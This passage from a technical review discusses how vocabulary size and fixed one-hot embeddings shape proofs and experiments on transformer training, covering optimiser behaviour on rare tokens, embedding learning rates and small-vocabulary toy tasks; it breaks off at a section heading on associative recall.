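Unlike capacity proofs, proofs about training track how the weights change under gradient descent, which repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Normally the embeddings change too, which makes the equations very hard to solve. Many proofs avoid this by fixing the embeddings in advance, either as one-hot vectors or as linearly independent vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Both choices require a width d of at least V.

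### Why one-hot vectors separate the equations

Take a model with a single matrix W that turns the embedding e(x) of the current token into scores for the next token. After an example with input x, gradient descent adds η times the outer product of g and e(x) to W. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and g is the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities. The scores that the model gives after another token x′ then change by

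η × g × [e(x) · e(x′)].

If the embeddings are one-hot, the dot product between any two different tokens is zero, so a vocabulary of V tokens gives V problems that can be solved separately. In the two-dimensional arrangement used earlier, "tea" and "king" have a dot product of −1, so a step that raises the score of "cup" after "tea" by 0.1 lowers it after "king" by 0.1, and the next step on "king" may undo the gain. If training also updates the embeddings, the dot products change too.

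Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Scan and Snap*, use this separation to solve the training of a one-layer transformer. The model reads a sequence and predicts the next token, using the last token as the query that determines how much attention each earlier token receives. They track two V × V tables instead of the embeddings and attention weights. Each entry of Z is the attention score between a query token and an earlier token, and each entry of Y is the score that an earlier token contributes to a possible next token. In an ordinary transformer, both tables are products of narrower matrices and have rank at most d, but here every entry can vary freely. For a vocabulary of 32,000, each table would have about a billion entries, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that training such tables directly would be impractical.

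Because the query is one-hot, a sequence that ends in "drank" changes only the "drank" row of Z. Suppose that such sequences continue with either "tea" or "coffee", that "the" occurs in both kinds, and that "kettle" and "saucer" occur only before "tea". All scores start at zero, so each word first receives attention in proportion to how often it occurs. Tian and colleagues prove that words tied to a single next token, like "kettle" and "saucer", gain attention, while a word common to several next tokens, like "the", loses it. Among the words that gain, the more frequent ones pull ahead according to

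(ratio of attention)² − 1 = growth factor × [(ratio of frequencies)² − 1].

If "kettle" is twice as frequent as "saucer", the bracket is 3. When the growth factor reaches 5, the left side is 15 and "kettle" receives four times as much attention as "saucer". Growth slows to a logarithmic rate at a time of about 2K ln V divided by the learning rate of Y, where K is the number of possible next tokens. The attention pattern then appears to stop changing.

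This freezing time grows only with the logarithm of vocabulary size, so going from 30 tokens to 50,000 would roughly triple it. The number of possible next tokens, K, is a bigger problem, because the proof requires the vocabulary size, V, to be much larger than K². For a vocabulary of 50,000, K would have to be far below 224. In a language model any token can come next, so K equals V and the assumption fails whatever the embeddings look like. When Tian and colleagues trained one-layer and three-layer transformers with ordinary embeddings on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, attention in the first layer did become sparse and then freeze. That matches the predicted behaviour, but sparse attention could have other causes, and the result does not confirm the formula for the timing.

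*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) takes the separation further. Every token and every position has its own axis, and each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it in. With 10 symbols and 20 positions, the vectors have 30 entries at first and 120 after two layers. With GPT-2's vocabulary and 1,000 positions, they would have about 205,000 after two layers. In the paper's task, each token depends on one earlier position, set by a hidden graph that is the same for all sequences, while the probabilities vary between sequences. The paper proves that a simplified two-layer transformer learns the graph, because the gradient of its first attention layer measures the dependence between each pair of positions, which is strongest for directly linked positions. The architecture is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only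 transformer only if the ordinary one is wide enough to keep all this information separate. The proof also needs sequences much longer than the vocabulary size, so that the last token has occurred often enough to show what tends to follow it. When each token depends on the one before it, the trained model contains an induction head, but the evidence for induction heads in language models comes from inspecting those models, not from this proof.

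### Where structure is stored when embeddings can learn

Fixing the embeddings also removes one place where a model could store what it learns. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) shows the effect of this in a one-layer transformer that fills in hidden words. In the paper's artificial documents, every word belongs to exactly one topic and every document mixes a few topics.

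They first trained only the embeddings, with attention spread evenly over the document. The best embeddings have larger dot products between words of the same topic than between words of different topics. Next they froze the embeddings as one-hot vectors and trained the attention layer. Its value matrix, which determines what each attended word contributes to the prediction, developed a block for each topic, so a visible word raised the scores only of words from its own topic. With the value matrix in this form, the best attention weights favour words of the same topic. In tests with ten topics of ten words each, training only the embeddings or only the value matrix gave a loss only slightly higher than training everything. The same behaviour can therefore come from different mechanisms. One-hot embeddings cannot encode topics, so in a proof that uses them, the topic structure has to appear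 in the attention layer.

Li and colleagues then looked for topics in five pretrained language models, all from the BERT generation and far smaller than current ones. They assigned words to 100 topics using a standard topic model fitted to Wikipedia, and kept only words strongly linked to one topic. The table gives the average for same-topic word pairs divided by the average for different-topic pairs, so a ratio of 1 means no topic structure.

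| Model | Similarity of embeddings | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| BART | 2.80 | 1.35 |
| ALBERT | 5.64 | 1.33 |
| ELECTRA | 5.98 | 2.14 |
| RoBERTa | 6.44 | 1.40 |
| BERT before training | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both places hold topic structure in all five models, but the amount in the embeddings varies widely. BERT's low figure may partly reflect a component shared by all its embeddings, which would push the ratio towards 1. The measurements are correlations, so they do not show how much the models rely on either one when they predict a word.

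Embedding width can also matter because it limits the output scores. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) study what arrangement of vectors a model reaches after very long training. They ignore the architecture and assume that the network can give each context any vector. The table of scores, with a row for each token and a column for each context, has rank at most d, the embedding width. Once d is at least the vocabulary size V, this limit no longer matters, and Zhao and colleagues can work out the best table from the data.

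They find that the table splits into a part that settles at finite values and a part that keeps growing. Suppose "tea" follows one context 90 per cent of the time and "water" follows it 10 per cent, while for another context the figures are 20 and 80 per cent. In each context, the difference between the scores of "tea" and "water" settles at a finite value that gives the right probabilities. A word that never follows either context should have probability zero, which no finite score can give, so the gap between its score and those of "tea" and "water" keeps growing. This growing part depends only on which words follow each context, not on how often. It eventually dominates, so the vectors of the two contexts end up pointing in the same direction.

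The predicted geometry closely resembled that of a trained four-layer transformer, but the setting was very small. The training data was a set of simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The model had a width of 128 and was trained until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. A 12-layer transformer trained on 100 less simplified stories showed a similar pattern, which Zhao and colleagues compared with an approximation because the exact prediction required too much computation. When the width d is smaller than the vocabulary size V, the rank limit returns and the theorems no longer apply. Long contexts also rarely repeat in the training data of large language models, so usually only one word follows each context.

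### Learning with fewer dimensions than tokens

Choi, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models*, prove that training can succeed with d well below V when all the embeddings are trained together from a random start. Their result is limited to a context of one token, since their model has no attention and maps the embedding directly to the output.

Choi and colleagues measure success by the fraction of the avoidable loss that training removes. Assigning every token equal probability scores 0, and predicting the true probabilities scores 1. If d is at least some constant times √V, then with high probability the score stays above 7/8 after the first 1/d of the training run. The proof must show that training doesn't get stuck at a poor solution where the gradient is zero. At any such point, they find a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so the small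 random disturbances that their training method adds at every step let the model escape. The softmax adds upward curvature, but the total it can add is limited. By choosing among d embedding directions, they can reduce its contribution to about V/d², which is small once d is well above √V.

GPT-2 has a √V of 224 and a width of 1,600, and gpt-oss has a √V of 448 and a width of 2,880. Language models may therefore have enough dimensions by this standard, although the theorem does not give a numerical value for the constant.

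Its assumptions about the data are much further from language. It gives all input tokens equal weight, which ignores the uneven word frequencies described by Zipf's law. The true scores must also form a low-rank matrix and, after subtracting each row's average, lie between −B and B for some B that does not grow with V, so no next token can have a probability above e^B/V. The smaller experiments used B = 3, which for a vocabulary of 50,000 would cap every probability at 0.04 per cent. A probability of one half, which is not unusual after a word like "United", would require B to be at least 10. The theorem allows a B this large, but its constants depend on B.

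In experiments, training worked even where the theorem does not apply. Choi and colleagues trained models on randomly sampled pairs with up to 16,384 tokens and as few as 32 dimensions. That is 512 tokens per dimension, compared with 70 for gpt-oss. All 78 runs with a true table of rank 8 ended above 7/8. At higher ranks, some runs were still below 7/8 but improving when training stopped.

Another of their experiments shows that interactions between tokens, which a one-hot model leaves out, can help a model generalise. In the capacity proofs, these interactions appeared only as interference. The experiment kept a quarter of the tokens out of the inputs during training but still used them as answers. When predicting what follows these tokens, models with tied weights scored above 0.96, because training on a token as an answer had also shaped its vector as an input, while models with untied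 weights scored near zero.

### A one-hot proof tested on natural text

Some results from models with one-hot tokens describe real language models, at least early in training. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) analyse an attention-only transformer whose weights are all V × V matrices over one-hot tokens, but they assume nothing about the structure of the text.

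The output matrix is the easiest to follow. With all weights at zero, the model gives every token a probability of 1/V. Each time token i is followed by token j, gradient descent raises entry (i, j) and lowers the whole of row i slightly. Averaged over the text, the entry after s steps is approximately

s × η × P(i) × [P(j given i) − 1/V],

where P(i) is the share of the text made up by token i. The matrix thus starts as a table of which tokens follow which, weighted by frequency. The value matrices grow in proportion to (sη)² and the attention matrices in proportion to roughly (sη)⁴, so attention is the last to develop. Li and colleagues saw the same order in their topic model.

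Im and colleagues guarantee this approximation only for a very short time. With three layers, sequences of 200 tokens and a learning rate of 0.005, their condition covers five steps. In practice it held much longer. They trained such a model on children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. Over 100 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights never fell below 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, by which time the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing, to 5.35.

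They then tested Pythia-1.4B, a language model with published checkpoints from its training. Because its matrices are not V × V, they passed every token through the model and used the resulting vectors to calculate how strongly each layer related each pair of tokens. At early checkpoints, these relations agreed closely with those computed from 100,000 samples of web text, in every layer for the token representations and in all but the first for attention. The agreement weakened later in training, starting in the early layers. Comparing overall patterns of similarity is a looser test than comparing weights, but it suggests that the first stage of learning still occurs when d is smaller than V and the model has feed-forward layers, which the proof leaves out.

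### Rare words and the choice of optimiser

The factor P(i) in the formula above makes a rare token's row grow slowly, which has a large practical effect because word frequencies follow Zipf's law. Developers usually train language models with the optimiser Adam, and almost never with plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients still move at a reasonable speed. Its advantage over gradient descent is much larger on language than on images, and Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trace much of the difference to rare words.

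They trained the small version of GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and divided the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10 per cent of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rare tokens, while Adam made progress on every group. To check that frequency was the cause, they created the same imbalance in image data. To the ten classes of handwritten digits, each with about 5,000 images, they added about 10,000 new classes of five images each, made by stamping small barcodes onto copies of the digits. Gradient descent had no trouble with the original dataset, but it made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the new one. A standard image network trained on photographs showed the same gap between the optimisers when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, but not when the classes were equally common.

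The gap between Adam and gradient descent also appeared when every step used the whole dataset, so small batches that miss rare classes are not the cause. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage, and they found that imbalance does not always slow gradient descent. If the training examples have nearly orthogonal input vectors, gradient descent learns each example separately and fits rare classes as quickly as common ones, so a toy dataset built that way would hide the effect of imbalance.

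Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, work out how the slowdown depends on vocabulary size. Their model is a single V × V matrix in which row k predicts what follows token k, and the loss is the squared error. The inputs are one-hot, but all examples with the same current token share an input vector, so frequency still matters. If token k makes up a share πₖ of the text, the average gradient of an entry in its row is πₖ times that entry's error. Each step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηπₖ, and after t steps

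error = (1 − ηπₖ)ᵗ × initial error.

A higher learning rate would help the rare tokens, but if η exceeds 2/π₁, the error on the most common token grows at every step. Kunstner and Bach use η = 1/π₁. Under Zipf's law πₖ/π₁ is 1/k, so the fraction of the error that remains for the kth most common token after t steps is (1 − 1/k)ᵗ, or about e^(−t/k). After 1,000 steps, almost no error remains for the 100th most common token, but 37 per cent remains for the 1,000th and 90 per cent for the 10,000th.

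Because the loss squares the error, t steps are enough to learn roughly the 2t most common tokens. Under Zipf's law, these make up a share of about ln(2t)/ln V of the text. Kunstner and Bach also assume that the tokens following any given token obey Zipf's law, which makes each token's contribution to the initial loss proportional to its frequency. The fraction ε of the avoidable loss that remains is then about 1 − ln(2t)/ln V, which gives

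t ≈ ½ × V^(1−ε).

With 32,000 tokens, gradient descent needs about 90 steps to remove half of the avoidable loss, but about 5,700 to remove 90 per cent. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the number of steps needed to remove 90 per cent by 1.87. If all tokens were equally common, the same formula would give zero error after one step, for any vocabulary size. In this model, the difficulty therefore comes from the token frequencies, and a task with 50,000 equally common symbols would not reproduce it.

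As a stand-in for Adam, Kunstner and Bach study sign descent, which moves every entry by the same amount η in whichever direction reduces its error. It learns rare tokens as fast as common ones, but entries that have reached their target keep jumping back and forth across it. The largest entry in a row is about 1/ln V, so reaching it in t steps requires a step size of about 1/(t ln V). Each of the row's V entries then has an error of about half a step. The sum of the squared errors, relative to the initial loss, is about V/(6.6t²), so the number of steps needed grows with √V. For 32,000 tokens, removing 90 per cent of the avoidable loss takes a little over 200 steps instead of 5,700.

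Sign descent is not always better. If frequencies fell off faster than under Zipf's law, the number of steps gradient descent needs would stop depending on V, while sign descent would still need about √V. Kunstner and Bach checked their predictions on web text with 32,000 tokens, and both methods came close to the predicted curves, even though real frequencies follow Zipf's law only roughly. The test used the same bigram model, so it confirms the assumption about frequencies but does not establish the exponents for transformers. The GPT-2 experiment supports the behaviour in transformers, since rare tokens lag under gradient descent and much less under Adam.

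The one-hot assumption is less of a problem here than in the other proofs because it partly holds for language models. A language model looks up each token's input embedding in a table, so the embedding receives a gradient only from texts that contain the token, however few dimensions it has. Tying the input and output matrices weakens this separation between tokens, because every row then also receives updates as a possible output.

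### How fast the embeddings should learn

Vocabulary size also affects how to set Adam's learning rates. Tuning them on a very large model is expensive, so engineers prefer to tune a small model and adapt the settings to the larger one. Maximal update parametrization, or μP, gives rules for doing this as the width d grows. It keeps the embedding learning rate constant and divides that of the other layers by d, so the ratio of the embedding rate to the others grows in proportion to d. The theory behind μP assumes that d goes to infinity while the vocabulary size V stays fixed, so the vocabulary is small relative to the width, as in the toy tasks. Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, let both grow and find a ratio of about √d.

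They analyse one step of sign descent in a model with only an embedding matrix and an output matrix. The step moves each of the d numbers in a token's embedding up or down by the embedding learning rate. This changes the score of any output token by a sum of d terms. If the movements had nothing to do with that output token's weights, the terms would largely cancel and the sum would grow as √d. If all of them pointed the right way, it would grow as d. But each movement responds to errors on all V output tokens at once, so it is only weakly aligned with any one of them. The typical change in a score is proportional to

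√(d + 2d(d − 1)/(πV)),

where π is the usual constant, 3.14. The second term, which comes from alignment, is larger than the first only if d exceeds about 1.6 times V. In the modular addition model, it is 0.7 times the first. In Llama 3.1 405B it is 0.08 times the first, and in gpt-oss 0.01. In language models, then, the effect of an embedding update grows roughly as √d.

For updates to the output matrix, the second term has an extra factor, the token's squared frequency divided by the average squared frequency. For the most common tokens under a Zipf-like law, this factor is proportional to V and cancels the V in the formula, so the effect of the update grows in proportion to d. To keep both effects steady as the model widens, the embeddings need a learning rate about √d times that of the output layer. This assumes that both matrices start with weights of similar size, which worked best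 in Hayou and Liu's experiments. This result also depends on realistic frequencies, because if all tokens were equally common, the extra factor would be 1 and the ratio would not depend on width. The calculation gives a different result for rare tokens, and Hayou and Liu suggest that an ideal rule would take each token's frequency into account.

In small transformers with two hidden layers and widths from 256 to 4,096, the best embedding learning rate fell as the width grew, roughly as the √d rule predicts and contrary to μP, though with considerable scatter. Hayou and Liu then trained a billion-parameter model of width 2,048 on 1.75 trillion tokens. One run used the same learning rate for every layer, as is common, and another multiplied the embedding rate by √2,048, or about 45. The second run had a lower training loss throughout and predicted WikiText better. Ratios above 45 helped only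 marginally more. These results are good evidence for using a higher learning rate for embeddings than for other layers, but the large runs all had the same width, so they don't test whether the best ratio grows as √d.

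## Experiments that vary the number of tokens

In the training proofs, a larger vocabulary mainly slows learning. Experiments show that it can also change which solution a model learns. In the clearest case, Li and Webb (2026, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on an abstract pattern task, with vocabularies of 50 to 10,000 tokens.

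Each prompt has five tokens. The first three are an example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the last two begin a second instance that the model must complete. The answer is "king" after "tea rain tea king seven" (ABA) and "seven" after "tea rain rain king seven" (ABB). Li and Webb drew four different tokens at random for every prompt, so the model cannot infer the rule from any single token.

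A model could solve this task by representing "ABA" in the same way for all tokens, or by learning many separate facts about particular tokens. Both methods could produce the same answers, so Li and Webb used a causal intervention to distinguish them. They averaged the model's internal activations at the third token separately over 1,000 ABA prompts and 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. The difference between the two averages should reflect only the rule. They then added this difference to the third token's activations in every layer on new prompts, without changing the tokens. The flip rate is the share of these prompts on which the model then gives the answer required by the opposite rule. A high rate means that the model represents the rule in a form shared by all tokens, and that its answer depends on this representation.

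Li and Webb compared the models at the point where each first reached 95 per cent accuracy:

| Tokens (V) | Number of rules | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 500 to 10,000 | 2 | close to 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |

All of these models could do the task, so accuracy alone would not have shown any difference between them. The last row, where the rules were ten five-token patterns such as ABCBA, shows that more rules can make up for fewer tokens.

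Repetition in the training data is a more likely cause of the jump between 100 and 500 tokens than crowded embeddings. Crowding cannot explain the jump because the models have a width of 768, so even 500 tokens could all have orthogonal embeddings. With 50 tokens there are only 4,900 possible three-token examples (50 × 49 pairs, times two rules), and each occurs in about 400 of the 2 million training prompts, so a model can learn them one by one. Each example occurs in about 100 prompts with 100 tokens and in about four with 500 tokens. With 10,000 tokens, almost every example is new.

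### Training longer, or with a smaller model

Li and Webb conclude that the models with small vocabularies first solve the task using token statistics and acquire the abstract mechanism much later. When they continued training on 50 or 100 tokens long after the models had mastered the task, the flip rate rose sharply. With 50 tokens, the rise took about 6.5 times as many steps as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. This resembles grokking, in which a model generalises long after fitting its training data, but these models already handled new prompts correctly and only their mechanism changed late. The results of a small-vocabulary experiment may therefore depend on when training stops.

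The result also depends on the size of the model. Li and Webb trained a much smaller transformer on the 50-token task, with two layers, a width of 128 and about half a million parameters. Its flip rate was already 96 per cent by the time it reached 95 per cent accuracy. It learned more slowly than the larger model, and Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. At this one vocabulary size, shrinking both the model and the vocabulary, as toy experiments usually do, matched the large-vocabulary result more closely than shrinking the vocabulary alone.

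The mechanism a model learns affects its behaviour. In another experiment, Li and Webb trained models with half of the tokens appearing only in role A and the other half only in role B, then swapped the two groups for the test. Models with 100 tokens did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training but failed on the swapped ones. Models with much larger vocabularies succeeded on both kinds of prompts, even though they too could have solved the training task by learning each token's role.

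The number of tokens needed varies with the task. In a second task, the model reads two pairs and a query, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and must answer "tall". A similar intervention flipped 23 per cent of answers with a vocabulary of five, and nearly all at every larger size Li and Webb tried. Attention was unnecessary for either task, since a plain feed-forward network that read all the tokens at once also reached a flip rate of 100 per cent with a large vocabulary.

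### Half of the mechanism in a language model

Li and Webb took their task from earlier work on a real language model. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3 70B two complete examples of a pattern and an incomplete third, using tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000. The model completed the third example correctly 95 per cent of the time.

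Yang and colleagues traced the computation through three groups of attention heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads mark the last token of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier token it matches. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next. Unlike ordinary induction heads, which match repeated tokens, these match repeated roles (A or B). In later layers, retrieval heads find the token with the predicted role in the incomplete example, and the model outputs it.

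Their main evidence is causal. They copied activations between prompts in which the same token ends an example but plays a different role, as "tea" does in "tea rain tea" and "rain tea tea". This shifted the model's answer towards the rule of the prompt the activations came from. The effect appeared first in early layers, at the end of each example, and then in middle layers, at the last position of the prompt. When they kept the rule the same and swapped the tokens of the incomplete example, the effect appeared in later layers, where the retrieval heads are.

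Li and Webb found the first of these three stages in their own models. A causal test identified three heads in one layer that attend from the third token to the earlier matching token, as the heads in Llama do. The other two stages were missing. The small models appear to keep the two query tokens in separate subspaces, one for A and one for B, and to apply a rotation that depends on the rule and moves the correct token to where the output layer can read it.

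The evidence for this rotation is weaker than that for the heads because it comes from reading activations, not changing them. Li and Webb trained linear classifiers on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. The classifiers identified which token was A in layers 0 to 4, and which token was the answer from layer 7 on.

The toy task reproduces the language model's behaviour and the part of its mechanism that infers the rule, but not the part that applies it. That part did not appear even with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads would develop only with a greater variety of rules and more uncertainty about which one applies. Their prompts also contained only one complete example, while Yang and colleagues used two.

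### From abstract symbols to text and proofs

Researchers can also judge a toy task by training a model on it, then switching to real data and measuring whether the early training helped. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) did this with tasks such as removing duplicates from a list of symbols (SET), merging two lists without duplicates (UNION) and sorting a list (SORT). The default vocabulary was 100 symbols. A short warm-up on 2.1 million tokens from such tasks let a GPT-2-sized model reach its usual loss on web text with 55 per cent of the usual data. A model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 66 per cent after a warm-up of 82 million tokens.

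When Jiang and colleagues switched from abstract symbols to text, they replaced the token embeddings with new random ones, because the symbols have no counterparts in English. The benefit of training on the symbols must therefore come from the other layers. For natural language, keeping only the feed-forward layers worked best.

Another experiment varied the vocabulary of the warm-up from 25 to 500 symbols and measured how well the models then predicted Wikipedia text. Vocabularies of 25 and 50 gave worse results than 100. For SET and UNION, results did not improve beyond about 100, while SORT improved slightly at 200 and got worse at 500. This may be because SET and UNION treat all symbols alike, while a model sorting 500 symbols has to learn where each one belongs in the order. The model loses any of that knowledge stored in its embeddings when they are replaced.

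Changing the number of symbols also changes the SET task. If a list has 32 symbols drawn at random from 25, about 14 of them are duplicates that the model must remove. If they are drawn from 500, only about one is a duplicate, and the task is close to plain copying. So these results do not show that the number of symbols matters apart from its effect on the task.

In *LIME*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in which the form of the problem stays the same. One task is to apply a rewriting rule. Given "a + b − c" and the rule "A + B = B + A", the model must produce "b + a − c". Each example draws its symbols at random from the vocabulary, so a larger vocabulary only makes each symbol less frequent. After this training, the models learned to fill in missing steps of formal proofs in IsarStep, a dataset with a vocabulary of 28,336 tokens.

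| Symbols in the rewriting task | Proof steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| no pretraining | 20.4% |
| 100 | 24.1% |
| 512 | 25.4% |
| 1,000 | 26.0% |
| 5,000 | 25.8% |
| 25,000 | 27.4% |

The smallest vocabulary produced the smallest gain, but that gain was still more than half of the largest. Each score is based on 5,000 test problems, which gives a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points. The three middle results are therefore practically equal, but the gap between 100 and 25,000 symbols is too large to be sampling error alone. Because large vocabularies were harder to learn, Wu and colleagues trained those models on 100 symbols for the first 10,000 steps and then switched to the larger set. This sequence may partly explain the better results.

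Wu and colleagues also discarded the embeddings and the output layer before the proof task. To test whether this mattered, they pretrained a model on a mixture of other synthetic tasks with as many symbols as IsarStep has tokens, and kept all its weights. It scored 26.7 per cent, compared with 26.9 per cent for the usual procedure. In both studies, transfer from abstract symbols to real data does not depend on the symbols' vectors.

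### When each token has its own meaning

More symbols helped, up to a point, in tasks where a model should treat all symbols alike. Text tokens differ in meaning, and a model has to learn about each one from the examples that contain it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that a larger vocabulary can hurt in that situation.

In their experiments, tokens stand for positions. They divided a line into V equal intervals, gave each interval a token and trained two-layer transformers to predict the path of a point that swings back and forth. The embeddings start out random, so at first the model has no information about which intervals are neighbours. After training, Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the embedding space along which the tokens lie in their true order. They scored the match by R², which is 1 for a perfect map. With T training tokens, the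 shortfall was close to

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × T^(−1.15) × V^(1.33).

Doubling the vocabulary makes the shortfall 2.5 times as large, and offsetting the increase takes about 2.2 times as much data. If the quality of the map depended only on the number of examples per token, T/V, it would take exactly twice as much. Since 2.2 is close to 2, most of the harm seems to come from having fewer examples of each token. Width had little effect above about eight dimensions.

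The measurement somewhat favours small vocabularies. The models had a width of 32, and a linear fit with 32 adjustable numbers can match about half of the variation among 64 random points, but only 3 per cent of the variation among 1,024. This could account for roughly a factor of two between those vocabulary sizes, but the formula gives a factor of 40, so most of the effect is real.

The behaviour carries over to larger scales, but the formula does not. Vafa and colleagues had earlier trained a GPT-2-sized model on 20 billion tokens of planetary motion, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 intervals. For those values the formula gives a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but Liu and colleagues measured 0.14. The data and model differ from those the formula was based on, but Liu and colleagues also saw progress slow markedly in their own experiments once they had a lot of data.

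Even in this setting, a smaller vocabulary is not always better. It gives a better map from limited data, but its predictions are coarse because each token covers a wide interval. When Liu and colleagues measured how accurately models predicted planetary orbits, an intermediate vocabulary did best, and the best size grew with the amount of training data. In the simpler task, the map for a 7,000-token vocabulary kept improving between 1 million and 100 million training tokens, while the map for a 128-token vocabulary had largely stopped improving.

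### What else changes with the vocabulary

Most of these experiments changed more than the number of tokens. If the training set stays the same size, a larger vocabulary leaves fewer examples of each token. In real text, a larger vocabulary also changes how often each token occurs and makes sequences shorter, because strings that used to take several tokens now take one. The effect of any of these changes could be mistaken for an effect of vocabulary size itself.

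A dispute from 2026 shows how easily this happens. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained a transformer of width d = 576 on an artificial language in which every sequence is one repeated symbol. Learning became harder as they raised the vocabulary size V from 1,024 to 131,072, although a transformer can represent the solution at any vocabulary size. They attributed this to the output layer, which reduces the errors on all V scores to only d numbers as it passes them back to the rest of the network during training. They ruled out a lack of data because each symbol occurred about 300 times even with the largest vocabulary.

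Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, objects that repeating a symbol within a sequence adds no independent example of it. With sequences of 64 tokens, the largest vocabulary had only about five sequences per symbol. Murugan tested this on a simpler model that had to map each symbol to a fixed partner. With 128 training positions per symbol, the model reached 100 per cent accuracy when those positions were spread over 128 separate sequences, but only 27 per cent when they came from two sequences of 64.

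Murugan then varied only the number of possible outputs. The model read Wikipedia text byte by byte, so there were 256 possible inputs and 256 possible correct answers. Murugan added output classes that were never correct, which left the data, byte frequencies and sequence lengths unchanged. With 256, 1,024 and 4,096 classes, the average loss over repeated runs was 2.259, 2.253 and 2.264. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

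The test shows that a larger set of outputs does not by itself slow a small model down. This may not hold for real tokens, because a model can learn to lower the scores of all the unused classes together, after which they no longer matter. It can't do this with a real vocabulary, where each token is sometimes the right answer. Murugan points out that added classes are no substitute for a natural tokenizer, and that the largest model in the study had only 2.26 million parameters.

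Murugan also tested the returning error signal in that largest model, which had 8,192 tokens and a width of 96. Halving the number of directions in the signal raised the loss by 0.06, without changing the predictions or the training of the output layer. Halving the rank of the output layer raised the loss by 0.18. At least at this scale, most of the harm from a narrow output layer therefore came from restricting the layer itself.

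In real language models, it is hard to change the number of tokens without also changing their frequencies. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens on the same text. Even the smallest vocabulary had a single token for nearly all of the 2,500 most common words, which make up about three quarters of the text, so enlarging it mostly added rare tokens. In a model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, a larger vocabulary lowered the average loss on the common words by about 0.1 but raised it from 11.2 to 13.4 on the 20,000 rarest words. The overall loss still fell slightly, from 3.18 to 3.14, because common words dominate the text. A model with 450 million parameters showed the same pattern. This trade-off between common and rare words cannot arise in a toy task whose symbols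 are all equally common.

### Class number and skew in in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the number of classes and their frequencies separately. They trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and asked for the label of a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could store the labels in its weights. When the ninth character had already appeared in the sequence, the model could also copy its label from there. To test this second ability, called in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used new characters and assigned their labels afresh for each sequence.

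Increasing the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened the storage of labels in the weights. Fewer examples per class do not fully explain the weaker storage, because the model with 1,600 classes learned the stored labels much more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each class. In-context learning also required sequences in which the same character appeared several times, as words do in a text about one subject. Chan and colleagues reached 12,800 classes by rotating and mirroring the images, which improved in-context learning further. But some characters look the same when rotated or mirrored, so one image could have several labels, and they found that this alone favours in-context learning.

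When all classes were equally common, the models learned from the context and stored almost nothing. When the frequencies were skewed, they stored the common classes and became worse at using the context. The same model could do both well when the frequencies approximately followed Zipf's law, but its accuracy on rare classes was still at chance when the context wasn't helpful.

Li and Webb extend this work from behaviour to the mechanisms behind it. Their main result agrees with the earlier finding that with more symbols, a model relies less on what it has memorised about each one. During training, however, some of Chan and colleagues' models went from using the context to relying on stored labels, whereas Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models went from using token statistics to using an abstract rule. One possible reason for the difference is that Chan and colleagues kept the labels fixed,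 so storing them remained useful.

Li and Webb drew all tokens with equal probability, so their threshold of a few hundred tokens does not correspond directly to a vocabulary size for text. If 10,000 tokens followed Zipf's law, the 100 most common would account for more than half of all draws, and many patterns would repeat as they do in a small vocabulary. Llama-3 70B was trained on text with this kind of skew and still developed symbol abstraction heads.

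## Recall tests with small vocabularies as guides to architecture

Researchers have also used toy tasks to decide how to build language models. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Many groups have looked for replacements that need less computation, but training a large language model to test each idea would cost too much. Several of them have instead used associative recall, a task in which a model reads pairs of keys and values and must produce the right value when a key appears again. Early versions of the task used 10 to 40 symbols.

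### Ten symbols and a fixed-size memory

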